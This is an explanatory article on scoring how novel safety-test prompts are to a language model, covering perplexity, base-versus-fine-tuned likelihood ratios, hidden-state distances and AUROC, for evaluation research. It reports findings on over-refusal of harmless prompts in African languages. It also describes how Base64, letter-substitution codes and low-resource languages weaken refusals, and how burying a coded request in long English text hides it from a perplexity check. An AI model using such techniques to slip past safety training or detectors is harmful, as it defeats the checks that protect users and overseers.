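# Measuring how novel a safety prompt is to a language model from the model's own likelihoods and activations

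## What it means for a prompt to be novel to a model

A safety evaluation uses a set of prompts to test whether a language model declines the requests its developer wants it to decline. The results are evidence of how the model will handle other people's prompts only to the extent that the test prompts differ from those the developer trained it on. If the tester reuses training prompts, a perfect score shows little more than that the training worked on those prompts. Testers would therefore like to measure how new a prompt is to the model, and several measures use the probabilities the model assigns to the prompt or its internal activations while processing it.

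### Language models and their training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. To write, it picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. That text includes many languages, computer code and many unusual formats, and the model acquires some ability in most of them.

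A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions and has no particular tendency to refuse them. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Part of this training teaches the model to follow instructions. Another part, safety fine-tuning, uses human preferences or feedback from other AI systems to teach it to refuse certain kinds of request. The refusal rate is the share of prompts the model refuses, and refusing harmless prompts is called over-refusal.

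A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds a correction computed from the earlier tokens, and a small network adds another. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention lets the hidden state of a late token carry information about everything before it, so researchers who want a single vector for a whole prompt often use the hidden state of its last token.

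### Novel relative to what

A prompt is novel only relative to a reference set, so a claim that a prompt is out-of-distribution (OOD) is incomplete without a stated distribution. For example, a question in Swahili would be very unusual in a collection of English safety prompts but ordinary in a collection of Swahili web pages.

How novel a prompt appears depends on the reference set it is compared with, as an experiment in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* shows. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, and combined it with a detector that measures how far a conversation's hidden states lie from those of a reference set. The detector used Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the reference set varies in each direction. With the threshold set to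 flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the combination flagged 98.4% of a set of harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. After they added 20 benign Swahili samples to the reference set, it flagged only 7.6% of the same conversations.

A prompt to a commercial model can be novel relative to at least two reference sets, the pretraining text and the safety training data, and it can be novel relative to one but not the other. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard account of what happens then, which it calls mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied dataset than safety training does, so the model gains abilities that safety training never covered. A prompt that uses one of those abilities gets a competent answer, while the model would refuse the same request in plain English.

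Their clearest example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, gave an on-topic answer to 3% of 32 harmful prompts in plain English. When both the prompt and the requested reply were in Base64, it answered 34%. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to make sense of the encoded prompts, and 91% of its replies were unclear. The failure therefore requires a model that can decode the prompt. Text that is unfamiliar from both pretraining and safety training tends to produce confusion rather than a harmful answer.

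Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data of the models they tested, so "absent from safety training" was a plausible inference from the models' behaviour. They also described a second way for safety training to fail, competing objectives, in which a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. This can happen with prompts in ordinary English, so a failure to refuse is not by itself a sign that the prompt was novel.

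### Four running prompts

Four prompts will serve as test cases for every measure.

- The plain request is one English sentence asking for help with a petty act of vandalism, phrased much like the prompts that developers use in safety training.
- The Swahili request is a faithful translation of that sentence.
- The coded request is the English sentence again, with each letter swapped for another according to one simple fixed rule.
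- The stew question is a harmless request, in Swahili, for a bean stew recipe.

The plain request is closest to what a developer trained on. *SomaliBench Eval*, a study of refusals in Somali, starts from the observation that developers usually train and test safety in English first. That training may not carry over to the Swahili request. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave three open models the same harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. Because developers rarely publish each language's share of pretraining text, they estimated it from the language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Swahili makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten best-represented languages and 43.9% in the six least-represented ones.

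The models varied widely around that average. In Swahili, Qwen2.5-7B refused 22.9% of the harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 38.6% and Gemma-2-9B refused 86.2%. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a study by government AI safety institutes, found a similar split between Mistral Large and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Across the ten languages tested, non-English safeguards were only slightly behind English ones overall (within about 10–15%), but in Swahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category. These are all small or mid-sized open models, so the numbers may not carry over to the largest current systems. The concern is still current, though. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on testing for weapons and hacking risks from the Frontier Model Forum, an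 industry body, warns that safety training can degrade in lower-resource languages.

Gemma may refuse 86% of the time because its developer included Swahili, or something close to it, in the safety data, in which case the Swahili request is not very novel to Gemma. Or the safety data may have been just as English as Qwen's, and Gemma generalizes better from them. The result is evidence of good generalization only in the second case. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so an independent measure of novelty would help tell them apart.

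Whether the coded request is an instance of mismatched generalization or just noise depends on which model receives it. When Wei and colleagues tried a letter-substitution code in 2023, 62% of GPT-4's replies and 91% of those from Anthropic's Claude v1.3 were unclear. They expected that later models might handle codes that GPT-4 could not.

The stew question tests for false alarms, because it is as far from an English safety dataset as the Swahili request is but contains nothing a model should refuse.

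### What a novelty score may be tracking

A number computed from a model's probabilities or hidden states always measures something. The trouble is that at least four different things could move it:

- how rare the text is, compared with what the model met in pretraining;
- how far the prompt lies from the prompts in safety training;
- whether the model recognizes the request as harmful, in the limited sense that harmful and harmless prompts leave different hidden states;
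- how strongly the model tends to refuse.

Someone testing generalization cares only about a prompt's distance from the safety training prompts. For the running prompts, the four senses of novelty differ roughly as follows. The entries are expectations, and the Swahili ones vary a good deal by model.

| Prompt | Rarity of the text | Distance from English safety prompts | Recognition of harm | Tendency to refuse |
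| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | Low | Small | Present | Strong |
| Swahili request | Moderate | Large | Present, often weaker | From weak to strong |
| Coded request | Very high | Large | Only if the model can decode it | Unclear replies likely |
| Stew question | Moderate | Large | No harm to recognize | Weak |

A model that recognizes a prompt as harmful normally refuses it, but hidden states show that recognition and refusal can occur separately. Zhao and colleagues studied three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, taking hidden states at the last token of the user's message and at the last token of the fixed markers that a chat system adds after it. At each position, they averaged the hidden states of harmful prompts that the model had refused, and separately those of harmless prompts that it had answered. Then they checked which average the prompts outside these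 two groups were closer to. Harmful prompts that the model had answered mostly resembled the refused harmful prompts at the end of the user's message, but resembled the answered harmless prompts at the end of the markers. So the first position mostly reflected harmfulness, and the second mostly reflected whether the model would refuse.

Aziz and colleagues found a compatible result across languages. They derived a direction in the hidden states from well-represented languages, and it still separated harmful from harmless requests in poorly represented ones, including in many cases where the model went on to answer. But harmful prompts in the poorly represented languages scored lower along this direction, below the range in which the models usually refuse. If that is right, the Swahili request may be novel enough to escape refusal even though it is familiar enough for the model to recognize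 as harmful.

A model's behaviour is also a poor guide to either quantity when the model is weak in the language. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, a 2026 case study of Hausa, a major West African language, reports that an untuned model refused 100% of harmful Hausa prompts. A judge model rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and the untuned model was unhelpful on 74.4% of benign prompts. It mostly could not write usable Hausa. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), most Somali outputs from three of the four models were off-topic or incoherent, so a missing refusal did not mean that the model had complied. In *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, models often refused close to 50% of harmless prompts, perhaps because individual words looked unsafe. In contrast, the three models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused between 0.8% and 9.0% of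 harmful Swahili requests. A prompt like the stew question probably belongs with those Swahili requests, but a tester can't assume that.

### Judging a score: AUROC and recall at a fixed false positive rate

Researchers commonly use two statistics to check whether a novelty score distinguishes prompts that are OOD relative to a stated reference set from ordinary prompts.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level. To measure recall at a fixed false positive rate, the tester sets a threshold that flags a small share of ordinary prompts, say 1%, and then calculates the share of target prompts that score above it.

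A novelty score can have a decent AUROC but low recall at a 1% false positive rate. Suppose 100 ordinary prompts score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and of ten novel prompts, two score 99.5 and eight score 80.5. Each of the two high scorers outscores 99 ordinary prompts, and each of the other eight outscores 80, so the novel prompt has the higher score in 2 × 99 + 8 × 80 = 838 of the 1,000 pairs of one novel and one ordinary prompt. The AUROC is therefore 0.838. With the threshold set at 99, one ordinary prompt (the one scoring 100) is a false alarm, which is a false positive rate of 1%. Only the two novel prompts at 99.5 are above the threshold, so recall is 20%.

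Aziz and colleagues report AUROC for how well their direction separates harmful from harmless prompts (above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages), while Feng and colleagues report recall at a 1% false positive rate. These figures are not comparable because AUROC describes the whole ranking, whereas recall at 1% false positives describes only the far end of it, which is the part that matters if someone has to review every flagged prompt.

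A detector's 1% false positive rate applies only to the ordinary prompts used to set its threshold. One detector had a 1% false positive rate on safe conversations resembling its training data but flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations.

### What the tester needs access to

The measures require different inputs. Embedding distances require only the text of the prompts and of the reference set, which an external embedding model turns into vectors. Perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the tokens of a text, requires the evaluated model's probabilities for the prompt's tokens. A likelihood ratio compares the log-probability of the same text under two models, usually a fine-tuned model and its base model, so it requires token probabilities from both.

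Mahalanobis distance requires the model's hidden states for the prompt and for a reference set. Measuring activation along the refusal direction, a direction in the hidden states that influences whether the model refuses, also requires hidden states. Finding that direction takes a batch of harmful prompts and a batch of harmless ones. In practice, getting hidden states means having the model's weights or working for the company that has them. Aziz and colleagues list the need for activation access among the limits of their method.

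None of this access includes the safety training prompts, which developers of commercial models seldom release. An outside tester usually has to use a public collection of harmful prompts instead, so even a perfectly computed distance only measures how far a prompt is from that collection.

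## Perplexity of the prompt under the evaluated model

Perplexity takes the least compute of the measures that use the evaluated model itself. The tester runs the prompt through the model once, without generating any text, and records the probability the model gave to the prompt's next token at each position.

### The calculation

For a prompt of N tokens, let p₁ be the probability of the first token, p₂ the probability of the second token given the first, and so on up to p_N. Then:

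perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N )

The logarithm is natural, so each term −log p is measured in nats. The term is 0 nats for a token that the model predicted with certainty and 6.9 nats for a token with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

Suppose the tokens of a five-token prompt have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2. Their surprisals (negative log probabilities) are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30, 3.00 and 1.61 nats, which add up to 8.99 and average 1.80. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 6.0. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, interpret perplexity as an average "branch factor". On that reading, the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, and there is no upper limit.

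The same formula works for the model's reply, but only the perplexity of the prompt is a candidate measure of the prompt's novelty. The perplexity of a reply depends on how the software chooses tokens as well as on the prompt. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared human writing with text generated from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The generated text had lower perplexity than human writing when the software favoured the most likely tokens, and higher perplexity when it sampled freely from the model's probabilities. A model can also answer a very strange prompt with a stock refusal, which will have low perplexity because the model has produced it so often.

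### Does perplexity track the pretraining text?

Pretraining raises the probability the model gives to the text in its corpus, so text unlike anything in the corpus should end up with low probability and high perplexity. Checking this requires the corpus, which most developers keep private.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, checked it with OLMo, a family of open models whose pretraining corpus, Dolma, is public. They began with a set of short true and false statements about cities, animals and similar subjects. Then they made altered versions of the whole set by adding typos, scattering stray punctuation, negating the statements, rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and machine-translating them into French and Spanish. For each version they computed two numbers:

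- the average perplexity of the statements under OLMo 7B Instruct, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions;
- the logarithm of the average number of times that the statements' 6-grams (runs of six consecutive tokens) occur in Dolma.

The correlation between the two was −0.69, with p < 0.05. Versions whose wording was common in Dolma tended to have low perplexity.

This supports using perplexity, but not very strongly. The test had 10 degrees of freedom, so it used 12 data points, each an average over one version of the dataset. A standard 95% interval for a correlation from so few points runs from about −0.2 to −0.9. More importantly, a safety tester wants to rank individual prompts, and a correlation between dataset averages doesn't show that perplexity can do this correctly. The statements were also short factual claims, not requests.

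Haller and colleagues then repeated their main analysis with 6-gram counts in place of perplexity. In that analysis, they train a classifier on a model's hidden states to separate true statements from false ones, and measure how fast its AUROC falls as the statements become more unusual. AUROC fell under both measures. They conclude that it falls faster with counts, based on standardized slopes of 0.91 for counts and −0.46 for perplexity (the signs differ because familiar text has high counts and low perplexity). But the paper's main text gives −0.46 as the slope for a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's perplexity slope for OLMo 7B Instruct is −1.37, which is steeper than the slope for counts.

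The results by subject also show how loose the relation between 6-gram score and perplexity can be. Among exam questions in 57 subjects, those on abstract algebra and world religions have similar 6-gram scores (5.1 and 4.9 on the log scale), but their perplexities under Llama 3.1 8B are 8.9 and 15.8. Perhaps algebra questions are more formulaic, so a model predicts them well without having been trained on those strings. The 6-gram counts also come from Dolma, which is not Llama's training corpus, so they are only a stand-in for counts in Llama's own training data.

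### What averaging hides

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, where surprisal is the negative log of the probability the model gave the token. A few very surprising tokens can therefore have little effect on the perplexity of a long prompt. A prompt of 100 tokens with a surprisal of 2 nats each has a perplexity of exp(2), or 7.4. If five of those tokens are replaced with tokens of 10 nats each, meaning the model gave each one a probability of about 1 in 22,000, the average surprisal rises to 2.4 nats and the perplexity rises to only 11.0.

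If the same five tokens sit in a prompt of ten tokens, with the other five still at 2 nats, the average is 6 nats and the perplexity is 403. The two prompts differ only in how much ordinary text surrounds the surprising tokens.

People who try to get past a model's safety training often wrap a short request in a lot of other text. A page of ordinary English followed by one coded phrase can have a normal perplexity, even though the coded phrase determines whether the model refuses.

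A tester can instead report the highest perplexity over any ten consecutive tokens. In the 100-token prompt, this is again 403 if the five improbable tokens are next to each other. But ordinary writing also contains many improbable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues plotted the probabilities GPT-2 gave to each token of a human-written passage, and they vary far more than those of machine-generated text. An unusual surname or a product code can be as improbable as a coded word, so a score based on the least probable stretch will produce more false alarms.

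### Length, tokenization, language and the chat template

Several things that have nothing to do with safety training change a prompt's perplexity.

Text length also affects the score, and averaging over tokens only partly removes the effect. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, tried the summed log-probability as a novelty score, with paragraph-long film reviews as the reference set and reviews of one or two sentences as the novel texts. The AUROC was close to 0, because a short text has fewer tokens and so tends to have a higher total log-probability. Perplexity, which divides by the number of tokens, had an AUROC of 0.969 on the same pair.

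The opening tokens of any text are hard to predict because the model has little context for them, and in a short prompt they make up a large part of the average. Among the exam questions that Haller and colleagues used, those on high school European history were about sixteen times as long as those on world religions and had about half the perplexity (8.3 against 15.8), though subject matter may explain some of that difference. Safety prompts are often a single sentence, so they will probably look more novel than they are when compared with paragraph-long reference texts.

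Perplexity also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is a surprisal of 6.9 nats. If the word is one token, its perplexity is 1,000. If the tokenizer splits it into three tokens, the average surprisal is 2.3 nats per token and the perplexity is 10. Tokenizers usually split words in poorly represented languages into more pieces than English words, which lowers the perplexity of text in those languages. For the same reason, a tester can't directly compare the perplexities that two models with different tokenizers give to the same prompt. Dividing the total surprisal by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes the comparison between models, but not between languages with different scripts or spelling habits.

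How much translating a prompt raises its perplexity depends on the language. When Haller and colleagues translated their statements into French and Spanish, the perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B did not measurably increase. The model probably recognizes French from the first few words and predicts it well after that. Yet translation damaged the separation between true and false statements more than the perplexity would have suggested. So a French prompt could be far from a developer's English safety data, and the model could process it quite differently from the English original, without any sign of this in its perplexity.

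The chat template, the fixed markers that a chat system puts around each message, also affects perplexity. Suppose a message has 20 tokens at 3 nats each, for a perplexity of 20.1, and the template adds 20 tokens that the model predicts almost perfectly. Averaging over all 40 tokens lowers the perplexity to 4.5. Leaving out the template is not ideal either, because the model then predicts the message as if it were the start of a web page. The sensible choice is to keep the template as context and average only over the user's tokens. Any other text before the message, such as a developer's standing instructions, also changes the probabilities, so the tester has to hold it constant.

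### Changes of style and changes of topic

Arora and colleagues also divided novel text into two types for text classification. In a background shift, the features that change have nothing to do with the label. Their example is moving from film reviews to book reviews, where "movie" becomes "book" but the words that mark a positive review stay roughly the same. In a semantic shift, the change is in the features that determine the label, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

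They compared two novelty scores. The first was perplexity under a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned on the reference set, where low perplexity meant that a text resembled that set. The second was the confidence of a classifier trained on the same set, where low confidence was a sign of novelty. The table gives some of their AUROC values. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first.

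| Reference set | Novel set | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News, five topics | News, 36 other topics | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Encyclopedia entries, four categories | Ten other categories | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | Short film reviews (SST-2) | 0.989 | 0.859 |
| MNLI | MNLI with spelling errors in one word | 0.439 | 0.577 |
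| MNLI | MNLI with "and true is true" added five times | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| MNLI | Pairs that differ by an antonym | 0.045 | 0.553 |

The first two rows are semantic shifts, and perplexity did worse than the classifier on both. On background shifts caused by a change of domain, perplexity did better in 11 of 12 pairs. The misspelled word is also a background shift, but a tiny one, and perplexity missed it, as expected of a measure that averages over tokens.

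For safety prompts, the label is roughly whether the model should refuse, so language, spelling, format and tone are background features and the kind of harm is a semantic one. If the pattern carries over, perplexity will detect odd formats and rare languages but will mostly miss a new kind of harm described in plain English. That would be a problem because a tester may care a great deal about whether a model trained to refuse requests about weapons, for example, also refuses requests about a harm that nobody thought to include in its training. The pattern may not carry over, though, because GPT-2 is very small by current standards and Arora and colleagues studied reviews and news, not harmful requests.

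The reference set also differs. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the text they wanted to measure distance from. Someone who takes perplexity from the evaluated model can't choose the reference set. It is whatever the developer trained the model on, which is mostly the pretraining corpus.

### Why repetitive text looks familiar

The AUROCs in the last two rows of the table are much worse than chance. An AUROC of 0.045 means that the antonym pairs almost always had lower perplexity than the ordinary ones. Arora and colleagues attribute this to repetition. In the antonym pairs, the second sentence nearly copies the first, so the model predicts most of it easily.

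Repeating a sentence in the context can greatly raise the probability a model gives it. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1.0 as the sentence "Answer is A" was repeated. Holtzman and colleagues found the same feedback for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), sentences with a higher initial probability also reached higher probabilities when repeated. One possible cause of this feedback is that training corpora often contain a lot of repetitive text, as *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) points out.

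For example, suppose a model's loss on a ten-token sentence is 4 nats per token the first time and 0.1 nats per token on each of 19 further copies. One copy alone has a perplexity of 55. All twenty copies together have a loss of 40 + 19 nats over 200 tokens, which is about 0.3 nats per token and a perplexity of 1.3. Hardly any user writes such a prompt, and it probably appears in no safety dataset, but ranking by perplexity would place it among the most familiar texts.

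The most probable text is not typical text. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If you flip it 100 times, the single most likely sequence is 100 heads. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely, but there are more than 10²⁸ such sequences and only one all-heads sequence, so in practice you will get close to 60 heads and never 100. The all-heads sequence has a perplexity of 1.67 and a typical sequence about 1.96, so a tester who looked only for high perplexity would never flag the all-heads sequence.

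Information theorists call the set of sequences whose average negative log-probability per symbol is close to its expected value the typical set. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed a novelty test based on this set. They were trying to explain why an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images, even though it never generated anything that looked like a house number. They suggested that the house numbers, like the 100 heads, have high probability individually but lie outside the typical set.

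The test averages the negative log-likelihood over the training set to estimate its expected value, then takes the absolute difference between that and the average for the new inputs. Repeating this for many random samples of ordinary held-out data shows how large the difference normally gets. The new inputs count as novel if their difference is larger than that of almost all those samples, so a prompt can count as novel for being too predictable as well as too surprising. The test accepts a batch of inputs or just one, and *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) gives the single-input version as the absolute difference between an input's log-likelihood and the average log-likelihood on held-out training data. For a safety prompt, the tester could use the average negative log-likelihood per token over a reference set of prompts as the baseline.

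Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on images only. It caught the novel images in several of the difficult cases, but for the same pair of datasets the results varied drastically between types of model. Researchers also disagree about the explanation. Nalisnick and colleagues note that an earlier study by Choi and others considered typicality and decided it was not crucial. The rival explanation is that the models estimate probabilities badly for unfamiliar inputs. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues, from the success of its own outlier test, that the failures of plain likelihood are not clear evidence of bad estimates. This dispute may not matter much to someone testing a language model on repeated text. If a sentence has already appeared ten times in a row, predicting an eleventh copy is probably correct, but the low perplexity still doesn't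 mean that the prompt as a whole is common.

A two-sided test would flag the repeated sentence, but it would still miss any novel prompt with ordinary perplexity, such as a request in plain English for a new kind of harm.

### Fine-tuning may leave the prompt's probability mostly alone

So far the reference set for perplexity has been the pretraining text. Whether perplexity also gives any information about a prompt's distance from the safety training data depends on how the developer fine-tuned the model.

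Developers fine-tune chat models on conversations between a user and an assistant. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative log-probability, in nats, of the tokens the model is supposed to learn to produce. Many fine-tuning recipes mask the user's tokens, so they serve as context and only the assistant's tokens count towards the loss. Developers do this because they want the model to answer questions, not write them. Training on human preferences has a similar effect, since it raises or lowers the probability of the model's replies and doesn't use the probability of the prompt.

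Suppose the plain request from the running examples occurs a thousand times in a developer's safety data, always followed by a refusal. If the developer masked the user turns, fine-tuning didn't train the model to predict the words of the request. The request's perplexity can still change as a side effect, because fine-tuning changed the parameters that produce all of the model's predictions, but there is no particular reason for it to fall. The tester would see about the same perplexity as if the request had never been in the safety data.

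If the developer did not mask prompt tokens in the loss, fine-tuning directly lowers the perplexity of the safety prompts and of similar prompts. Perplexity then reflects the safety data, but it also strongly reflects pretraining. Masking is common but not universal, and an outside tester usually doesn't know whether a commercial developer used it.

The OLMo result fits the idea that pretraining dominates, since Haller and colleagues used an instruction-tuned model and its perplexity still tracked the pretraining corpus. They did not compare perplexity with the model's fine-tuning data, so the result does not test masking.

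Low perplexity is informative in one situation, when a long prompt that does not repeat itself has a perplexity near 1. The model has probably memorized such a prompt, so the tester should not count it as new. Many collections of harmful prompts are on the public web, and pretraining may have included them. Serrano and colleagues advise checking carefully that test data was not used in training if a model's perplexity on it is very close to 1.

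### The four running prompts

The plain request is a short sentence of ordinary English, so its perplexity should be low after the opening words. A low score is correct here because the request isn't novel, but the score reflects the ordinary wording. A plainly worded request for some harm missing from the safety data would get a similar score.

For the Swahili request and the stew question, perplexity depends mostly on how much Swahili the model saw in pretraining and on how its tokenizer splits Swahili words. Both prompts should get similar, moderately high scores. That is reasonable for a measure of distance from English safety data, since both prompts are equally far from it. But the scores would be the same if the developer had included thousands of Swahili refusals in safety training and masked the user turns from the loss.

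Perplexity therefore can't show whether Gemma-2-9B refuses far more Swahili requests than Qwen2.5-7B because its developer put Swahili in the safety data, but it can help show whether Gemma is simply better at Swahili. If Gemma's negative log-likelihood per character on ordinary Swahili text is much lower than Qwen's, better pretraining in Swahili becomes a plausible reason for the refusals. If the two values are about the same, that explanation becomes less plausible, and the difference in refusals more likely comes from fine-tuning.

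The coded request should have by far the highest perplexity of the four, since scrambled letters are hard to predict token by token. The tester can correctly infer from this score that the text is rare, but not whether the model can decode it. A user can also easily hide the high score by putting the coded sentence at the end of a few pages of ordinary English, which lowers the perplexity of the whole prompt towards that of the English.

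## Comparing likelihoods before and after fine-tuning

A prompt's perplexity under a chat model depends on how ordinary the text is and on whether fine-tuning made it more likely. Pretraining uses far more text, so ordinariness usually dominates. A tester who also has the base model, the pretrained model that the developer fine-tuned, can measure ordinariness separately and subtract it:

score(x) = log p_tuned(x) − log p_base(x)

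Here x is the prompt, and each log-probability is a sum over the prompt's tokens. The score is called a likelihood ratio because the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. A large positive score means that fine-tuning made the prompt much more likely, so the prompt probably resembles the fine-tuning data. A score near or below zero suggests that it doesn't.

Some things that distort perplexity largely cancel when the two models are compared. Both use the same tokenizer, so a Swahili word that splits into four pieces does so for both. Opening tokens and rare surnames are also hard for both to predict. The chat template's effect doesn't cancel, because only the fine-tuned model has learned the template. Counting its tokens would give every prompt a large positive score, so the tester should count only the user's tokens.

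### Background correction

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed this kind of correction in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* while working on bacterial DNA. They trained a neural network on sequences from known classes of bacteria, hoping it would give low probability to sequences from new classes. Its likelihoods separated new classes from known ones with an AUROC of only 0.626. The log-likelihood depended heavily on the percentage of G and C letters in a sequence, which varies a lot among both known and new bacteria.

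"Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection" treats each sequence as a mixture of background positions, which follow general statistics such as letter frequencies, and semantic positions, which carry patterns specific to the training data. If the two parts are independent, then p(x) = p(background) × p(semantic). The paper trains a second model on the same data with some of the letters, typically 10–20%, randomly replaced. This destroys most of the specific patterns but leaves the general statistics roughly intact. If both models predict the background equally well, subtracting the second log-likelihood from the first cancels the background terms and leaves only the semantic ones. On one pair of image datasets, this correction raised AUROC from 0.091 to 0.996.

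For a language model, the base model serves as the background model, though it matches that role less closely because it has learned far more than general statistics.

### A test between two sources

The ratio also follows from treating novelty detection as a choice between two hypotheses. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, suppose that a text came either from a reference source with distribution p_in or from another source with distribution p_out. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test puts a threshold on p_out(x) / p_in(x). Among tests that wrongly flag the same share of reference texts, it misses the fewest texts from the other source.

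Bayes' rule gives the same ranking. If a share α of all texts comes from the other source, and LR is the ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x), then the probability that x came from there is

1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α · LR)),

which rises with LR. The score defined above is the logarithm of the inverted ratio, so low values indicate novelty.

Using plain likelihood amounts to assuming that p_out is constant, so that a novel text is equally likely to be any string. This assumption poorly describes the unusual prompts people write, and it can make a very predictable text, such as one sentence repeated twenty times, look familiar when it isn't.

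The lemma's guarantee holds for the true p_in and p_out, which a tester doesn't have. The tester uses the fine-tuned model in place of p_in and the base model in place of p_out, so the quality of the test depends on how closely the models approximate these distributions.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer included Swahili translations of harmful requests in its safety data and counted the user's tokens in the training loss. Suppose also that the Swahili request and the stew question from the running examples are each 20 tokens long. The numbers are invented.

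| Prompt | Nats per token, base model | Nats per token, fine-tuned model | Perplexity, fine-tuned model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swahili request | 5.0 | 4.0 | 54.6 | 20 × 1.0 = 20 |
| Stew question | 4.2 | 4.0 | 54.6 | 20 × 0.2 = 4 |

The fine-tuned model gives both prompts the same high perplexity, so its perplexity alone can't distinguish them. But fine-tuning made the request much more likely. It made the stew question only slightly more likely, perhaps because training on any Swahili makes other Swahili easier to predict. From this difference, the tester would correctly conclude that the request is close to the fine-tuning data.

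Reading the scores as literal odds can be misleading. A score of 4 corresponds to odds of e⁴, or about 55 to 1. If both sources were equally probable beforehand, the stew question would have a 98% chance of having come from the fine-tuning data, which is false. It is safer to compare a new prompt's score with the scores of ordinary prompts and prompts known to belong to the reference set. The total score also grows with length, so the tester can divide by the number of tokens to compare prompts of different lengths, though a short prompt still provides less evidence.

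### Results on ordinary text

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, tested the ratio on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and on Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each model on a reference dataset with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. They put the base model's likelihood in the numerator, so high values mean novelty, but the AUROC has the same meaning. These are some of the results for the 7B Llama 2.

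| Reference set | Novel set | Plain likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newsgroup posts | Film review sentences (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Assistant requests, five intents (SNIPS) | Two other intents | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Assistant requests, 150 intents (CLINC150) | Requests outside those intents | 0.821 | 0.917 |
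| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages (SMS) | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The first two rows don't show much, despite their impressive numbers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 0.008 to newsgroup posts being far longer than SST-2 sentences, and perplexity would probably have corrected much of this length effect without a second model. These pairs are also easy to tell apart. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) used distances between a pretrained model's internal vectors, with no fine-tuning, and got AUROCs of 1.000 and 0.990 on the same two pairs.

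CLINC150 is more relevant to safety testing because its novel requests match the reference requests in style and language and differ only in what the user wants. A plain English request for a kind of harm not covered in training would differ in much the same way. The ratio beat plain likelihood on CLINC150, but a method that used the 150 intent labels reached 0.982. The larger Llama did no better than the smaller one (0.915).

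### Where the ratio helps least

In the text-message test, subtracting the base model's log-likelihood made detection worse. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers deliberately misspell words to get past filters, so their messages are not natural language. The base model also assigns these messages low probability, which makes it a bad stand-in for the source of the novel texts.

*Resultant* (2024) gives a general condition for when the correction helps. Subtracting a background model widens the average gap between reference texts and novel texts only if the background model gives the novel texts a higher likelihood than the reference texts. If it gives them a lower likelihood, the subtraction narrows a gap that already had the correct sign.

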